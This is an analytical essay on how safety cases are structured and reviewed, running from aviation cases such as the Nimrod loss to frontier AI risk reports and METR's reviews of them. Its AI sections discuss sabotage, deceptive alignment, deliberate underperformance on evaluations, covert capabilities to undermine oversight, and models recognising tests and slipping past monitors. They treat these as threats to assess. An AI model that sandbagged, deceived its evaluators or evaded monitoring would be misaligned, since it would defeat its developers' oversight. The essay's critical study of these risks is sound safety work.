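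Finally, a tree may affect what its writer looks for. Under ASEMS, a writer can build a tree downwards, by dividing the top claim into subclaims "for which evidence can be provided", or upwards, by arranging existing evidence to demonstrate the top claim. Kelly's six-step method for GSN, which Richard Hawkins of the University of York summarises in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works downwards. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, explains the basis for that strategy, divides the claim into further claims, and repeats this until evidence can support them. No step requires the writer to look for evidence that the claim is false.

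### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarises three of her charges. People who presume a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore other evidence. Teams often write the safety case after the design is finished, when it is too late to influence the system and there is more pressure to show that it is safe. They also treat the job as producing a document.

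These charges apply to safety cases in general, since a prose writer can also start with the conclusion and then look for support. The Hobbs experiment on writers is the only evidence so far that GSN itself makes this worse.

Habli and colleagues work at the university where GSN originated, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They also say that researchers have extended the notations, automated them and translated them into formal logic, but have done little serious work on whether safety cases are worth the effort. The main review of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". They warn that without better evidence, the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy".

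They do not conclude that safety cases fail, since most safety activities are very hard to evaluate. They want researchers to develop rival theories, including unfavourable ones, of how a safety case changes what engineers do, and to test those theories against each other. They mention that safety cases may work by prompting engineers to understand their system better. If so, a company that automated the writing could lose that benefit and still have an equally impressive document.

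### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review, called the deeper causes "organizational and managerial" in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

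The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up between 2001 and 2005 with QinetiQ as adviser, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Modifications from about 1979 and 1989 had contributed to the danger, so it was already there for the analysts to find. In November 2004, while this work was under way, a duct ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

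In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the people preparing the safety case had used proper "skill, care and attention". Hawkins quotes him calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", "riddled with errors" and "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that "missed the key dangers". An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* describes the safety case's production as "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism".

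These criticisms are about content and process. An engineer who has missed a fire hazard will leave it out of the safety case, whether the case is a GSN diagram or prose. Some of Haddon-Cave's remedies do concern form. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", and Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the six principles for writing them: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. But a writer could follow or ignore all six in either format. The accident shows how dangerous a bad safety case can be, but it gives no reason to think a different format would have prevented it.

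British military aviation kept using structured arguments afterwards. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. It also includes an example argument based on the principles of claim, argument and evidence.

Haddon-Cave's criticism made "paper safety" a familiar term for safety documents that satisfy a requirement but do little to make the system safer. Prose documents can have this fault too. The reports that led Kelly to promote GSN had hundreds of pages of analysis and hardly any argument, and their length could make them look rigorous. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors that a documented safety case is "not an end in itself", and that persistent faults in safety cases point to problems with how a company produces them. It expects a safety case to explain the system's weaknesses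 openly, for example in the summary, but a company can avoid doing this in any format.

### Changing the process

Hawkins argues that better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools, because writers already have all the notation they need. His method keeps GSN but adds to Kelly's six steps. After drawing each level of claims, the developers list the most serious challenges to it, decide how to deal with each one, and act on those decisions before drawing the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the developers keep updating it while the system is in use.

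His example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the claims below it are that the developers have adequately addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The hazard log lists no other hazards, so the diagram looks complete. Then the developers challenge it. The factory may not make the pump exactly as the design document describes. Someone may modify it, or a hospital may use it in a way nobody planned for. The hazard log also omits the risk of allergic reactions to the materials, which experience with earlier pumps has revealed.

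The developers add allergic reactions to the log and plan a way for users to report new hazards. They reject the worry about modifications because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. For the other two challenges, they plan separate arguments that the design document accurately describes the pump as manufactured and that users follow the user's guide.

Hawkins wrote this example to explain the method, so it does not show that real teams would find the hazards they had missed. The example fits what happened at QNX once engineers started asking for doubts.

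Even challenges can give a false impression of rigour once they are in a diagram. In another of Hawkins's examples, the claim that a team has identified all threats rests partly on a structured brainstorm. Someone objects that a structured brainstorm is not a good approach. The reply is that standards recommend it, and a cross through the objection marks it as defeated. But a method that standards recommend can still miss a threat. Hawkins uses the example only to show how to draw an objection and a reply. A reader who saw the cross without reading the reply could easily think the objection had been resolved.

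### A template for AI cyber risk

AI safety researchers have borrowed notation from these older industries. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) used CAE to show how a company could argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They call this an "inability argument", an argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the company identifies the easiest ways in which someone could misuse the model, such as a person without technical skills using it to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It then tests the model on hacking exercises that resemble those tasks. This doesn't work for novel attacks, because nobody knows what they would look like. The template therefore supports claim C2.2, about novel attacks, with three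 kinds of evidence:

- The company monitors the model, its use and the wider threat landscape.
- The company will revise the safety case if monitoring uncovers a new risk.
- The company can respond effectively, if necessary by taking the model offline quickly.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote the template's claim C2.2, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". They object that the template supports this claim with evidence "instead of arguments", and so leaves out a core part of safety case notation.

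They are right that the template has no argument node at this point, but that does not break the rules of CAE, because Adelard lets writers leave out the node when the step is straightforward. In GSN, a strategy can't point to evidence, so every finished branch ends with a goal that rests directly on a solution, including those in the GSN example that Feakins and colleagues offer in the same paper. The missing node matters in C2.2 because the step is not straightforward.

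Written out, the argument would be something like "We will notice any novel attack and stop it before it does unacceptable harm, so the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks." The evidence does not establish the premise. A company that monitors for attacks may still notice one too late, and a company that can take its model offline may decide not to. The template never states this premise, although Goemans and colleagues list both objections to it as defeaters. They note that harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, especially if the model is open source and people have already downloaded copies, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

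Even if the company could always respond in time, "no risk" would be too strong, since monitoring can only find an attack after someone has begun it. Monitoring and withdrawal are safeguards, so the branch also isn't an inability argument. A company could provide all three kinds of evidence for a model that was very good at inventing new attacks. The accompanying text is clearer about this than the diagram, because it explains that the template uses monitoring when testing in advance may be impossible.

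The notation seems to have both revealed this gap and partly hidden it. Because C2.2 has its own label, with its evidence directly below, Feakins and colleagues could point out the problem in one sentence. AISI, the British government institute that helped write the template, lists as an advantage of explicit structure that it makes it easier to find specific disagreements and see where an argument might break down. But Feakins and colleagues only point out in that sentence that a node is missing, not what belongs in it. A reader has to think about what the claim and its evidence mean to see that the claim is much stronger than the evidence.

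Other readers may find the format reassuring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the template as an example of using CAE "to make safety arguments coherent and explicit". The phrase comes almost word for word from the template's abstract, where it describes what Goemans and colleagues were trying to do. A single passing citation is weak evidence, but we would expect to see citations like it if notation lent authority to an argument.

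The template also makes three assumptions of completeness without giving evidence for them. The first, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition. The second is that the tests are adequate if the choice of tasks and the pass marks are adequate. The third is that a model will score below its true ability for only two main reasons, either because the evaluators did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities or because it underperformed on purpose. The second and third could easily be false. The template labels all three, which makes them easy to find, but a reader still has to work out which ones need support.

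Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical limit for acceptable risk because it would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can achieve yet. They acknowledge that the claims in their template are binary, so it can't express that a company is 80% confident in one of them. They suggest adding probabilities, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found it difficult to put numbers on confidence when they applied a newer assurance method to a cyber inability argument.

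### The critics' own diagram

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise process. They argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when a company reports that its tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They worry that AI safety cases could slide into paper safety, although they think the researchers' evaluation methods are rigorous. They propose instead a GSN argument that covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

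Its top goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument below it examines two hazardous events. One involves a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The test that exposed the gap in C2.2 also exposes one here. Controls on these two events show that the system will not lead to a catastrophe only if it has no other way to cause one. A major cyberattack, the subject of the template they criticise, is one obvious possibility.

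Feakins and colleagues know that the list is incomplete. They present the diagram as a basic illustration of how evidence about risk can support a safety argument, not as proof that any particular system is safe. In an appendix caption, they say they focus on "two of many potentially hazardous events". The caption below the full diagram in the main text omits this and explains how to trace the argument from the top goal down to the evidence. The definitions attached to the top goal could in principle limit it to the two events, but then it would mean much less than its wording suggests.

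Writers often put such a limit in the surrounding text. Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch an AI safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and state next to it that they do not claim such a case would be "sufficient or sound". Someone who copies a diagram into a presentation may copy the big claim at the top and leave out the caveat.

GSN has simple ways to show the limit in the diagram. The writer could narrow the top goal to "Neither of these two hazardous events leads to catastrophic impact". Or they could keep the broad goal and add a third branch, "No other hazardous event leads to catastrophic impact", with the hollow diamond that marks an unfinished line of argument. The template by Goemans and colleagues, which uses CAE, similarly presents cyber risk as one part of a larger safety case and marks the other parts as outside its scope. It also includes a claim that the list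 of risk areas is complete and that the combined risk is acceptable. The template is more carefully scoped than the critics' top goal.

The evidence in the GSN example comes from published AI safety research, including Evan Hubinger's 2022 forum post on how likely deceptive alignment is. That is reasonable in an illustration, but a real safety case would need results from the system the company wants to release. GSN uses a circle for both a forum post and a year of testing, so the reader has to open the document to tell which it is.

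## How do frontier AI risk reports argue, and what have reviewers found?

Goemans and colleagues wrote a template and Feakins and colleagues drew an illustration, so neither argument was about a real model. Anthropic has published arguments about its own models since 2025, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and studies their risks, has reviewed several of those arguments. METR lists many of its objections separately, so we can ask of each one whether another format would have exposed the fault.

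### From the pilot to the August report

Anthropic's first risk report was a pilot about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic finished the main draft in August 2025 and sent it to METR and an internal team of critics (Anthropic, 2025). Samuel Bowman of Anthropic writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report.

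AI safety researchers often sort safety arguments into three kinds: the model could not do the harm, it is not inclined to, or people would stop it. Bowman found this division into capability, alignment and control inadequate for today's models. The pilot combines the kinds. Anthropic made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
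2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine "pathways" to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or influencing decisions in a major government. For each pathway, it named the factors that reduce the risk and estimated how strong they are.

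Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also uses numbered claims, and the sabotage section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report has much the same headings. But "Claim 1: Prior expectations" and "Claim 2: Alignment assessment" are noun phrases, which can't serve as goals in GSN. Readers have to find the claims in the text below these headings.

The February report's other three sections, one on automated research and two on different kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, have no numbered claims in their headings. All four sections follow roughly the same plan, describing the threat, the models' capabilities and the safeguards before assessing the overall risk. Kelly's complaint about standard headings also applies to this plan.

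In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview dropped the numbered claims and grouped the material by type of evidence, such as experience with earlier models, checks during training and relevant capabilities. The numbered claims returned in the 186-page August Risk Report. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, has eight of them, some with numbered subclaims. The headings are now full statements, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low".

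| Document | Date | How Anthropic divided the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 2025 | Three general claims, then nine pathways |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Numbered claims, some with noun phrases as headings |
| Risk Report | February 2026 | Four types of risk, with numbered claims only for sabotage |
| Update on Mythos Preview | April 2026 | By type of evidence |
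| Risk Report | August 2026 | Three types of risk, with eight numbered claims for misalignment |

The reports' form changed several times in about a year, and not always towards more structure. This may be useful experimentation, but it makes the reports harder to compare. The numbered lists of pathways make some changes easy to spot. For example, the pilot had nine pathways and the February report had eight, because Anthropic no longer listed leaks that sabotage the developer as a separate pathway.

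In 2025, OpenAI reported its assessments mainly in system cards, which present a model's test results by type of danger. Google DeepMind published reports that compared a model's abilities with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An outside organisation can also write the argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

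### What METR found in the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives separate verdicts on 16 claims. Three are overall conclusions, three are the general claims above, and nine state that a particular pathway adds little risk. The sixteenth is the inference that if the risk is low on all nine pathways, the overall risk of sabotage is low. This assumes that the list of pathways is complete, just as safety arguments in other fields assume that the list of hazards is complete. METR listed the inference as a separate claim, judged the support for it sufficient and agreed with it.

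METR found significant problems with the reasoning for three of the 16 claims and with the information provided for three. It found no problem serious enough to overturn the main conclusion, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was low.

METR objected that it could not tell which evidence mattered most. Anthropic supported its first claim with evaluation results, informal early tests and the model's similarity to earlier models, but did not explain how much it relied on each. METR wanted the report to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

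Neither numbering nor a diagram would have fixed this. In GSN, the three kinds of evidence would appear as three identical circles under one goal. A sentence such as "We rely mainly on the evaluation results, and without them we would not make this claim" would do better. METR classed the problem as minor, but anyone updating the argument needs to know whether the claim still holds if one evaluation turns out to be faulty.

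Several of METR's other objections to the pilot resemble the errors that Greenwell and colleagues found in older safety cases.

- **Irrelevant evidence.** Anthropic cited the fact that people can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that it is unreliable on complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence at all, because a very capable model might be just as easy to trick.
- **A vague term.** The second claim is about "complex" tasks, and METR wanted to know how complex. It suggested defining them by their length.
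- **Missing information.** Anthropic argued that its training would make it hard for the model to underperform on purpose, but did not describe the training in enough detail for a reader to judge.
- **A disputed premise.** Anthropic thought that a misaligned model would usually have little to gain from appearing less capable than it is. METR disagreed.

A diagram would help most with the first of these, because it would put the evidence directly beneath the claim. It could also draw attention to the word "complex", but only if the reader asked what the word meant. The last two depend on knowledge of how companies train models and what goals a misaligned model might have.

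In addition to reading the text, METR interviewed key Anthropic employees and read an internal critique. Early in the review, it also sent the company a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, and asked it to confirm them. The checklist revealed unwritten assumptions, which Kelly and McDermid's diagrams can't do.

The report improved as a result. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic resolved more than the difference between these counts. The improvement came from reviewers asking questions and writers answering them, much as it did at QNX, and Anthropic did not need a new notation to achieve it.

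METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March and again found that Anthropic presented most of the evidence clearly, but METR objected to the reasoning in multiple places. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful goals. METR was concerned that the model might recognise that it was being tested, which would make the results less informative. Anthropic's report had a subsection on this question under its third claim, but the two organisations still disagreed about how strong the objection was.

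### The automated research argument as an outline

The February section on automated research, about five pages long, covers the danger that AI models speed up progress in a technical field so much that they upset the balance of power within or between countries. If the models also had dangerous goals of their own, the models themselves could cause the harm. Anthropic rated the risk "very low".

The report's summary gives the core of the argument in two sentences. In evaluations, Opus 4.6 could carry out long software engineering tasks to a high standard, but Anthropic thought it was far from able to fully automate research and development in key fields. Anthropic also cited a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. In Holloway's outline format, the argument looks roughly like this:

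- **Claim 1:** It is very unlikely that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model from the same company, will cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.
  - **Claim 1.1:** Opus 4.6 is far from able to fully automate research in key fields.
    - *Evidence for:* the staff survey.
    - *Evidence against:* Opus 4.6 completes long software engineering tasks to a high standard.
  - **Claim 1.2:** Anthropic's other models are less capable than Opus 4.6.
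  - **Claim 1.3:** Anthropic keeps checking its models for research abilities and dangerous goals.

Claim 1.1 is about *full* automation, but the danger Anthropic describes comes from rapid acceleration. The argument therefore needs another premise, such as "AI cannot dangerously accelerate research without fully automating it." Once written down, this premise looks doubtful. If a model did 90% of the work on a project in almost no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take about a tenth as long without being fully automated.

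This was one of METR's main objections. It wrote that the overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research before full automation. METR found this gap without the outline, but the outline lets even someone who knows little about AI find it by comparing two lines.

There is a similar gap between fields. The people who answered the survey work at an AI company, while Claim 1 covers research in any field. If AI models could transform drug development before they could transform AI research, a survey of AI researchers might give no warning. To rule this out, the writer needs a premise such as "AI research will be among the first fields that AI automates", with a reason to believe it. According to the summary, Anthropic is particularly interested in AI research because accelerating it could lead to many further risks from AI. That is a good reason to worry about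 the field, but it doesn't show that AI will automate it early.

METR's objections to the survey are different. It thought that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, for several reasons that a line reading "Evidence: the staff survey" would hide:

- **Sample size.** METR wanted more people to take part.
- **Answer options.** METR wanted the options to be finer. If the lowest option were "under 50%", for example, someone who thought an outcome had a 1% chance would tick the same box as someone who thought it had a 45% chance.
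- **Framing.** METR recommended changes to how the survey presented its questions.
- **Calibration.** People's estimates are calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like this one.
- **A counting error.** Anthropic's summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no".

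The counting error matters more in a small survey. If 19 of 20 people answer "no" and one leaves the question blank, a company that reports 20 negative answers makes its staff look unanimous. The twentieth person may have been unsure, or may have thought the answer was "yes" but not wanted to write it down.

The writer could have added a subclaim that the survey is a reliable guide to what Opus 4.6 can do, and FAN would have required something like it. Readers would then have known what to question. To judge the subclaim, they would still need to know something about surveys, and they would need the number of respondents, the exact wording of the questions and the individual answers. A good paragraph or a table could provide those details, but an outline that only named the survey would not.

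METR concluded that, from the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, since Opus 4.6 was publicly available and automating a major field would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against partial acceleration, which a company might not notice or disclose.

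METR thought that the risk was very low, but found the February argument for that conclusion inadequate, or not cogent in Holloway's terms. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic planned to change the section after receiving the criticism. In the updated version, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

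METR was more positive about the evidence in the sabotage section, where Anthropic numbered its claims, than in the section on automated research. The numbering may have helped, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that, because the sections differ in other ways. The sabotage section is about 45 pages long, nine times the length of the other, and it followed a pilot that METR had already criticised in detail. A writer who numbered every claim in the five-page section could still have relied on a weak survey.

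### How the August argument divides the risk

By August, Anthropic had added much more structure to the argument about misalignment. The quantity it wanted to estimate was the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents. It divided this into three parts:

1. Harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts through one of eight listed pathways.
2. Harm from misalignment that arises by itself and acts in some other way.
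3. Harm from misalignment that a person or another AI model deliberately builds in.

Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", deals with the second part, the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. The support is mainly that Anthropic thought hard about possible pathways and could come up with only these. A reader may think this is weak, but the assumption is easy to find and challenge because it has its own number and about two pages of text. Claim 8 covers deliberately engineered misalignment.

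Most of the argument is about the first part, which Anthropic divides again by type of misalignment. Some is already known from the models' behaviour. Unknown misalignment may be context-dependent, appearing only in response to particular inputs, or pervasive, appearing across a wide range of them. For each type, the expected harm is roughly a product:

> chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would threaten × chance that nobody prevents the harm

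Matching Anthropic's numbered claims to these factors gives the following table.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would threaten | Chance that nobody prevents the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No numbered claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |

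One cell is empty because none of the headings for the eight claims or their subclaims mentions how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do. The gap is therefore in the list of claims itself, not just in a reader's interpretation of it.

The omission may not be a mistake, though. A product can be small even if one of its factors is large, so a cautious writer can assume the worst about one factor and argue only about the others. Claim 3 is about *severe* misalignment, which suggests Anthropic already had large harms in mind. If so, the missing claim would be "We assume that this harm would be catastrophic", and it would make the argument more cautious. A GSN writer could put that sentence in an oval marked A.

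If a report assumes the worst about one factor, its case for low risk depends on the other two. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has unknown pervasive misalignment, and a 40% chance that nobody prevents the resulting catastrophe. The risk is then 0.4%, or one in 250. These numbers are only illustrative, but "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" may not combine to give a low risk when the harm is a global catastrophe.

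The headings also show how Anthropic supports Claim 3. It has four subclaims, each based on a different source of evidence:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that this kind of misalignment is *unlikely*.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is *somewhat unlikely*.
- It is *somewhat unlikely* that the actual training produced it.
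- The alignment assessment makes it *unlikely*.

From these, Anthropic concludes that the misalignment is *very* unlikely. No single subclaim is that strong, but the inference can still be sound because separate evidence accumulates. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance of misalignment, and each of the four findings is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the findings are independent, the odds in favour of an aligned model are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, and the chance of misalignment falls to just over 1%.

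However, the findings are not fully independent. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both depend on this claim, because the absence of bad behaviour is good evidence only if testers would have noticed bad behaviour. If Claim 1 were false, those two findings might be almost worthless as evidence. The odds against misalignment would then be 9 to 1, which is a 10% chance of misalignment.

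The numbered list puts Claim 1 alongside the claims that depend on it, as if each supported the conclusion separately. In GSN, arrows would lead to Claim 1 from the claims that depend on it, so a reader could see how many there were. Kelly and McDermid's method of following the arrows after a change would work well here. Anthropic does make the point in words, since the first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

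The August report is better structured than the February one in several ways. Its claims are statements, many include a qualifier such as "somewhat likely", and the assumption about completeness is explicit. Splitting the risk into factors also makes the missing claim easy to notice. It would have been harder to find in the pilot, where each pathway had its own mix of mitigating factors.

### What reviewers made of the August report

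In February, Anthropic had rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". It now rated the risk from misalignment "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. New facts about the models had weakened the argument while its structure was improving.

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it removed nothing.

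The three reviewers took on the review before Anthropic announced an update on independent evaluators, so they did not have the access to information described in that update. They expected later reviews to have different terms. In the pilot, METR could question Anthropic's staff and ask the company to confirm its assumptions. Someone who has only the report can check whether its claims support one another, but not whether it omits an inconvenient fact.

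METR also examined the August section on automated research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was about what was happening inside the company, so a reader could not have settled it by studying the argument in any format.

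The chemical and biological weapons section contains a clearer example of a fact missing from an argument. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make such weapons, and the February summary lists them among the protections for Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that these filters had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February summary mentions exemptions for vetted users, but not the contractors. A diagram of the summary would have correctly linked the filters to the claim they support, but it would not have shown that millions of conversations had bypassed them.

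Outsiders may also know that evidence exists but be unable to see it. In the pilot, Anthropic made fairly small redactions and marked each one in the text, and METR thought they were justified. The redactions were much larger in METR's broader study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, published in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

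METR was able to publish its main conclusions about the risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is a little like a GSN diagram with some of the evidence circles left blank. Readers can see where the missing evidence belongs but have to trust METR's judgement of how strongly it supports the conclusion. That judgement was not easy even with full access, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

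## Which format suits a frontier AI risk report?

Anthropic could change the form of its reports so often because the rules leave the form almost entirely to the company. Any format still has to work within rules on matters such as who must receive the report, how often the company must revise it and what it may leave out.

### What the rules require

AI companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must report to the EU's AI Office before it releases a model with "systemic risk", roughly one capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing these conditions is close to Toulmin's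 rebuttal and to the "unless" clause in FAN. The company may express its risk estimates in words, as a matrix or as a probability distribution. None of the code's commitments or measures requires GSN, CAE or any other notation.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires less reasoning. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which can go in the system card. A company could probably comply with a list of tests and scores, without explaining why the scores show that the model is safe enough. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule may give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague paragraphs, since a numbered claim is easier to quote in a lawsuit.

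The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (ISO, 2022) is much stricter about structure. It requires an assurance case to contain a top claim with its supporting argument, evidence, and a narrative introduction. Each item of evidence needs a statement of its scope and uncertainty, and the writer needs some way to keep terms unambiguous. But the standard does not require a diagram and sets no requirements for the quality of the content, so a bad argument can conform. It also calls for a "convincing and sound argument" and defines soundness deductively, but elsewhere it allows for levels of confidence, which fits real safety arguments much better.

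UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, covers self-driving vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. It requires a "claim-based safety case", which a company could write in GSN, CAE or numbered text. The 2023 edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. A main contributor to the standard explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits the case for completeness and traceability. Experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The people who built the product are therefore largely responsible for criticising the reasoning, which is the hardest part of Kelly's staged review.

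Neither engineering standard is a legal requirement for frontier AI reports. The EU and California rules are more relevant, and they lead to several versions of each report. The EU's Code of Practice requires the company to give the AI Office the full text, with redactions only where national security law demands them, and to publish a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months and record what changed and why. It must update sooner if something seriously undermines the justification for accepting the risk. California law requires a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. It also requires a company that redacts its published documents to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

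### Four ways to lay out the report

A company could write free prose, or prose whose main claims have numbers and reappear in a summary table. It could also attach a GSN or CAE diagram to a prose report, or make the diagram the main document and attach text to its boxes. These are rough judgements of how each design would cope:

| | Free prose | Numbered claims and a summary table | Prose with a diagram attached | Diagram with text attached |
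|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and the public | Readable, but the argument may be hard to find | Readable, with a short way in | Readable, and they can skip the diagram | Hard without training |
| Outside reviewers and regulators | They may have to dig out the claims | Easy to find and cite a claim | Easy to trace support, if the two versions agree | Easy to trace support |
| Uncertainty | Can be precise, but easy to leave out | A column prompts the writer to state it | Mostly in the prose | Needs extensions or long notes |
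| Redaction | May hide which claim lost its support | The claim stays and its row shows the gap | Two versions to redact | A blank shape shows the gap |
| Revision every few months | Writers must reread everything | A column shows which claims to recheck | Two versions to revise | Arrows show what to recheck |
| Risk that two versions disagree | Low | Fairly low | High | Moderate |

Executives need the conclusion and the main doubts before they decide on a release, while outside reviewers need every step. A regulator must compare the report with the last one, and the public may see only a summary. ISO accepts that one system may need different assurance cases for different audiences. If a company publishes only one document, a diagram is a poor choice for the main text because few executives or journalists know GSN, and the untrained students in the experiment by Ottensooser and colleagues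 showed no clear gain from flowcharts.

A summary table suits all of these readers better, provided it does more than repeat the headings. Two rows with invented results show what it could hold:

| No. | Claim | Confidence | Rests on | Most important evidence | What would overturn it | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Our monitors catch the model's attempts at sabotage | Likely | – | They caught 196 of 200 staged attempts | The model can tell staged attempts from real opportunities | How the other 4 got through |
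| 7 | Sabotage of our safety research will not do serious harm | Somewhat likely | Claim 3 | Staff recheck important results | Staff skip the checks when a deadline is near | Nothing |

An empty cell under "Confidence" would be easy to spot, but a reader of free prose may not notice that the writer never said how sure they were. However, the table can't show how much the four missed attempts matter. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, a model that makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the monitors would probably catch the first attempt, so a company that shuts the model down after one alarm faces a risk of about 2%, while a company that keeps it running faces a risk closer to 64%. Explaining this takes a paragraph, so the table needs accompanying prose.

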